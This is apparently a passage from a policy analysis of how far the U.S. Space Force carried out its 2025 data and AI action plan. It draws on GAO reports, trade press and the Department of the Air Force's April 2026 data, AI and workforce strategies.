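GAO does not say how much data the 19th bought or whether it used the data in daily tracking. The squadron was already evaluating commercial tools for monitoring very distant orbits in 2023, so its purchases may have been for trials. GAO repeats the 2023 finding about the squadrons but does not say whether it still holds. The squadrons probably use some of the library's data, but there is no public evidence that either relies on it for daily tracking.

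GAO found that some officials were reluctant to use commercial data because of problems that a software connection would not solve. A data official at Space Training and Readiness Command said the command had no budget for licenses and believed it could not use data bought by other Space Force organizations. A data and AI official in Combat Forces Command, formerly Space Operations Command, was hesitant to use commercial data to train an AI agent, a program that can act on its own, because the official worried about losing access to the data when a contract ended.

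Staff at the Joint Commercial Operations Cell said that the data they buy stays in the library and that some licenses allow use across the government. They discuss such purchases at a monthly working group, but the officials with these concerns did not know the group existed. GAO recommended that the Space Force tell users about the group and how to access data the government has already bought. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

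The library's 2019 contract with Bluestaq expired on 31 July 2026, more than 20 months after the library became a program of record. In April, officials had planned to extend the contract by a year and separate the library from the marketplace, with Space Systems Command running the library as a separate effort. Four weeks after the contract expired, GAO reported that officials were still working on arrangements to continue the services.

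Congress may add further requirements. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defense policy bill calls on the Space Force to integrate more commercial data, according to *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026).

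## What was carried out, and what followed the plan?

Public evidence shows that the Space Force finished four of the plan's 34 activities and did some of the work on five others. The outcome of the remaining 25 is unknown. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force published broader strategies for data and AI, but they contain almost no deadlines.

| Outcome | Activities | What they were |
|---|---|---|
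| Done | 4 | Three acquisition steps for the Unified Data Library; continued research into emerging topics |
| Partly done | 5 | Governance bodies in the field commands; the innovation challenge; AI boot camps; outreach to partners; the library's software gateway |
| Unknown | 25 | All other activities, including the maturity assessment, the language model benchmark and the plan for fiscal year 2026 |

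"Partly done" includes work that ran past its deadline. Activities with unknown outcomes may still have been completed. The plan does not require public progress reports, and many of the 25 activities would produce internal memos, courses or meetings that the service had little reason to announce.

### Boards, outreach and research

By late August 2025, about a month before the fiscal year ended, all three Space Force field commands had set up boards to coordinate data and AI projects, according to conference coverage in *Military Space*, a SpaceNews newsletter (Erwin, 2025). Chandra Donelson, then the service's data and AI officer, said at the National Defense Industrial Association conference that the intent was for Guardians in operational units to see measurable benefits.

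The boards match Activity 1.1.4, but the plan also required charters, quarterly meeting reports and written goals. Erwin mentions none of these, nor any measurements of the benefits. In its August 2026 report on commercial space data, GAO cites data officials at two of the commands but does not say whether they hold the posts that the plan required the service to fill.

Donelson also invited companies to help with the plan, telling them to "call me, come meet with me." Activity 4.1.1 called for this kind of outreach, but the service has not said how many partners it engaged.

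At the same conference, Gillian Bussey, the service's deputy chief science officer, said that three university-led research institutes were operating. Erwin put the program's cost at about $115 million over five years. One institute, led by the University of Colorado Boulder and Virginia Tech, studies how to monitor activity in very distant orbits. This work satisfies Activity 4.2.2, under which the service only had to continue research into topics such as space domain awareness. But the institute won its contract in August 2023, before the service had published any data and AI action plan, so the 2025 plan did not lead to its creation.

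### The AI Challenge

Apart from the library, the innovation challenge has the clearest link to the plan. U.S. Space Force's *USSF opens registration for second annual AI challenge* (2025) states that the contest addressed key tasks in the plan. It began on 16 July 2025 and had more than 200 entrants by late August. The challenge was under way but unfinished at the 30 September deadline, because teams were not due to present their work to senior leaders until October and the awards ceremony was set for December.

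Each team needed a Guardian to lead it and could enter a project for operations, acquisition or staff support. Teams had to bring their own government-approved tools and use only public or made-up data. These rules limited the risk to sensitive information, one of the concerns behind the 2023 pause on generative AI. They also let a team win without showing that its project worked on the service's real data.

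The 2024 challenge had more than 350 participants in its final count, whereas the 200 entrants were counted partway through. The 2024 total also includes people from across the military, so it does not show how many Guardians took part. Kane's *Space Force Generative AI Challenge Empowers Guardians Through Education and Collaboration* describes how volunteers organized the event after senior leaders suggested it. Many who signed up knew little about AI. Classes ranged from the basics to technical subjects such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering.

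Kane lists three finalists. One team proposed personal fitness plans for people with irregular shifts, and another proposed a translation tool for messages to NATO allies. The third wanted to transcribe and summarize what launch crews say at their consoles, because launches were increasing but staffing was not.

The challenge also led to AskPolaris, a tool to help Space Systems Command staff fix computer problems without waiting for a technician. Sodders explains in *AskPolaris Project Highlights USSF/Academia Partnerships, GenAI Mission-Focused Solutions* that if technicians have solved a problem before, the tool should suggest the same solution. The developers found that most requests for help concerned common problems, such as trouble logging in to a laptop.

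Sodders calls AskPolaris one of the challenge's winning projects, but it is not among Kane's three finalists. Its team won a six-week boot camp connected with the challenge, then worked with University of Central Florida students for two semesters to build a proof of concept. The team hoped to begin user testing by November 2025 and planned to review the results in January 2026. Sodders wrote while the tool was still in development, so the article is evidence only of a prototype.

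The boot camp, which had about 50 Guardians in ten teams, is some evidence that Activity 2.3.1 was carried out. But the plan called for more than one boot camp, in partnership with the National Security Innovation Network. Sodders describes only one, sponsored by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organization that helps the military adopt commercial technology. The boot camp may also have taken place before the plan came out, since two semesters of student work followed the boot camp.

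GovCIO Media's *Flipping the Script on AI Adoption at Space Force* mentions a tool with a similar name, Polaris, which helps military families find childcare and information about a base when they move. Oliver Tannheiser, the Space Force's AI innovation lead, described it as a success of the AI Challenge.

### Activities with no known result

Every Space Force organization had to help develop a plan for fiscal year 2026 by 30 September 2025. Erwin reported a month before the deadline that the service would update its plan annually, but no 2026 edition has been found. The U.S. Space Force news page on data lists the March 2025 plan and the department's April 2026 strategies, with no new Space Force plan between them.

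That page is incomplete, since it also leaves out the June 2025 announcement of the AI Challenge. Activity 1.2.3 required the service to develop the next plan but not to publish it, so an internal version may exist. Fiscal year 2026 has ended, so a plan published today would be too late to guide that year's work.

The maturity assessment, the language model benchmark and the periodical "Momentum" do not appear in the public accounts of Donelson's remarks or in the articles on the AI Challenge. This is weak evidence that they were not produced, because those accounts had other subjects. According to GovCIO Media, Guardians can choose among 33 large language models, and the benchmark would give them a common test for deciding which ones to trust with space operations.

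The number of Space Force entries in the AI use case register is also unknown. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI uses across the department by February 2026 but thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The figure does not show how complete the Air Force's register was, but the Pentagon's central AI office still lacked a full count almost five months after the Space Force's deadline for registering all AI use cases.

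### Outside assessments

The trade press covered the plan when the service published it, mostly by summarizing its contents. DefenseScoop focused on data sharing, and MeriTalk and Inside Defense emphasized AI literacy. These articles help confirm what the plan contained, but they could not evaluate the work, which had barely begun. No independent evaluation of the finished plan is publicly known.

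In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO assessed nine Pentagon strategies and plans against the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy and found that they did not fully describe the resources and investments needed for AI, or the risks of adopting it. GAO has not applied this test to the Space Force's 2025 plan, so the comparison that follows is not a GAO finding.

The plan would probably fail on both points. It gives no budget, cost or staffing figures for any activity, so a reader cannot tell whether the responsible organizations had enough people or money. Its introduction describes threats from China and Russia, but the plan does not discuss the risks that concerned GAO, those of using AI, which could include unreliable answers or the loss of sensitive data.

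GAO's criticism covered plans as well as strategies, though it could be unfair to expect this much from an eleven-page list of tasks, especially when the service sets out its spending in separate budget requests. GAO recommended that the Pentagon tell the military services to include all the characteristics in future AI plans. It marked the recommendation as implemented after the Pentagon issued its 2023 strategy and, in March 2024, the guidance for carrying out that strategy. The Space Force published its plan a year after the guidance.

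One of the seven recommendations GAO made in 2022 is still open. The Pentagon has not yet issued guidance defining what the services and other organizations must do when they work together on AI. In August 2026, officials estimated that they would finish the guidance by April 2027.

GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the Pentagon oversees responsible AI. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished.

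The Pentagon's council on responsible AI also did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, most of the fiscal year covered by the Space Force plan. GAO's findings suggest the Pentagon's own office was struggling with work that SF/S6 may have left to it.

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organizations about one AI use each, and four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. The sample is too small to show how common that was. GAO did not evaluate the Space Force plan.

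### The department's 2026 strategies

On 20 April 2026 the department's Chief Data and AI Office announced a data strategy and an AI strategy for the Air Force and the Space Force. The U.S. Space Force announcement links them to the office's fiscal year 2026 goal to "institutionalize data and AI as core mission components".

In its data strategy, the Department of the Air Force wrote that poor labeling and cataloging had made most of its data impossible to find or use. It also listed an "inability to measure data readiness and effectiveness" among its failings. These problems make it doubtful that the department had met its older goal of being "AI ready" by 2025, which included having the basic infrastructure for AI.

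The proposed solution divides responsibility for data among "data domains", each covering a mission area and led by a general or senior civilian. The experts closest to the data would maintain it, while the Chief Data and AI Office would provide a searchable catalog covering the whole department. The data would stay where it was. The strategy does not explain how the Unified Data Library would fit into this arrangement, although the library could become one of the catalog's sources.

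The AI strategy has five "building blocks": data and infrastructure, workforce, partnerships, changes to working practices, and governance. These overlap with the Space Force plan's four lines of effort, but the commitments are broader and have no due dates:

| Subject | Space Force task due by 30 September 2025 | Department commitment in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up governance bodies in the field commands | Set up governance for each data domain |
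| Finding and sharing data | Connect the Unified Data Library to orbital analysis software and other systems | Provide a department-wide catalog |
| Tracking AI | Record all AI uses in the AI use case register | Maintain "visibility of all AI development activities" |
| Testing AI | Identify a benchmark for language models in space operations | Test AI continuously, with scrutiny that depends on the risk |
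| Training | Add literacy modules to at least two courses | Give all personnel basic AI literacy |

The Department of the Air Force left the details of the AI strategy to a later implementation plan. It promised to carry out the data strategy, which looks ahead to 2031, in phases with "clear milestones and accountability".

The implementation plan was not among the documents the department announced in April 2026, and no public version has been found since, though the plan may exist internally. Without a public version, outsiders have no deadlines for checking the department's progress on AI.

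### From managing risk to removing barriers

The AI strategy also changes the purpose of the Department of the Air Force's Data and AI Board, which is separate from the Space Force's own board. The department wrote that the board would move from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". A center of excellence will look for bureaucratic delays and refer those it cannot resolve to the board. If necessary, a case can go to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute.

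One reason to want fewer barriers is that, according to the data strategy, "excessive and complex documentation requirements" make it hard for staff to keep up with changing guidance. Another is that slow approval can leave troops without useful tools or push them toward unapproved ones, as Nicolas Chaillan warned during the 2023 pause.

Some barriers exist to catch unsafe or unreliable systems. Under the strategy, testers must still assess safety, capability and resistance to cyberattack, and the department must still obey laws, including those on privacy and information security. But the department wants only enough test evidence for a "rapid fielding decision", and it intends to challenge older requirements that are not set by statute and do not directly help combat forces.

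The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI could be vulnerable to such a challenge, because a secretary of defense adopted them by memorandum in 2020. The strategy does not mention the principles or propose waiving them. It also leaves unclear who will take over the board's work on risks that affect several organizations.

### The AI workforce plan

The department approved an AI workforce plan in the same month as the strategies, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026). The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes measures to recruit, retain and train specialists. The department intends to hire faster, offer financial incentives and match candidates with important projects. It also proposes a career path that would let AI experts be promoted without becoming managers.

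Under the announced changes, everyone would receive basic AI training, and people who hold or apply for AI jobs would have to prove their skills rather than just complete a course. This goes further than the Space Force's 2025 plan, which counted courses and events but did not test what Guardians had learned. The announcement gives no effective date for the new requirement.

The Air Force has since announced AI training for all its members. David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted leader, presented the program on 8 May 2026, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026).

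The Pentagon still has trouble identifying its AI workforce. GAO recommended that it assign responsibility for finishing a definition of that workforce and identifying its members. The Pentagon promised new guidance in August 2024 but had given GAO no further information by September 2025. The Space Force was supposed to write its own playbook for finding AI experts by the end of that month, and may have had to do it without a common definition.

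In August 2026 RAND, a nonprofit research institute, recommended short courses for officers and warrant officers in the Air Force and Space Force, offered when they need the skills. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, RAND favors certificates that people can accumulate over a career, partly through existing military education courses. RAND's report did not assess the Space Force plan.

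The Space Force had chosen the same courses for its literacy modules. But RAND found little research on whether such certificates work in military or government organizations, and it advised the department to run pilot programs and measure the results before expanding them.
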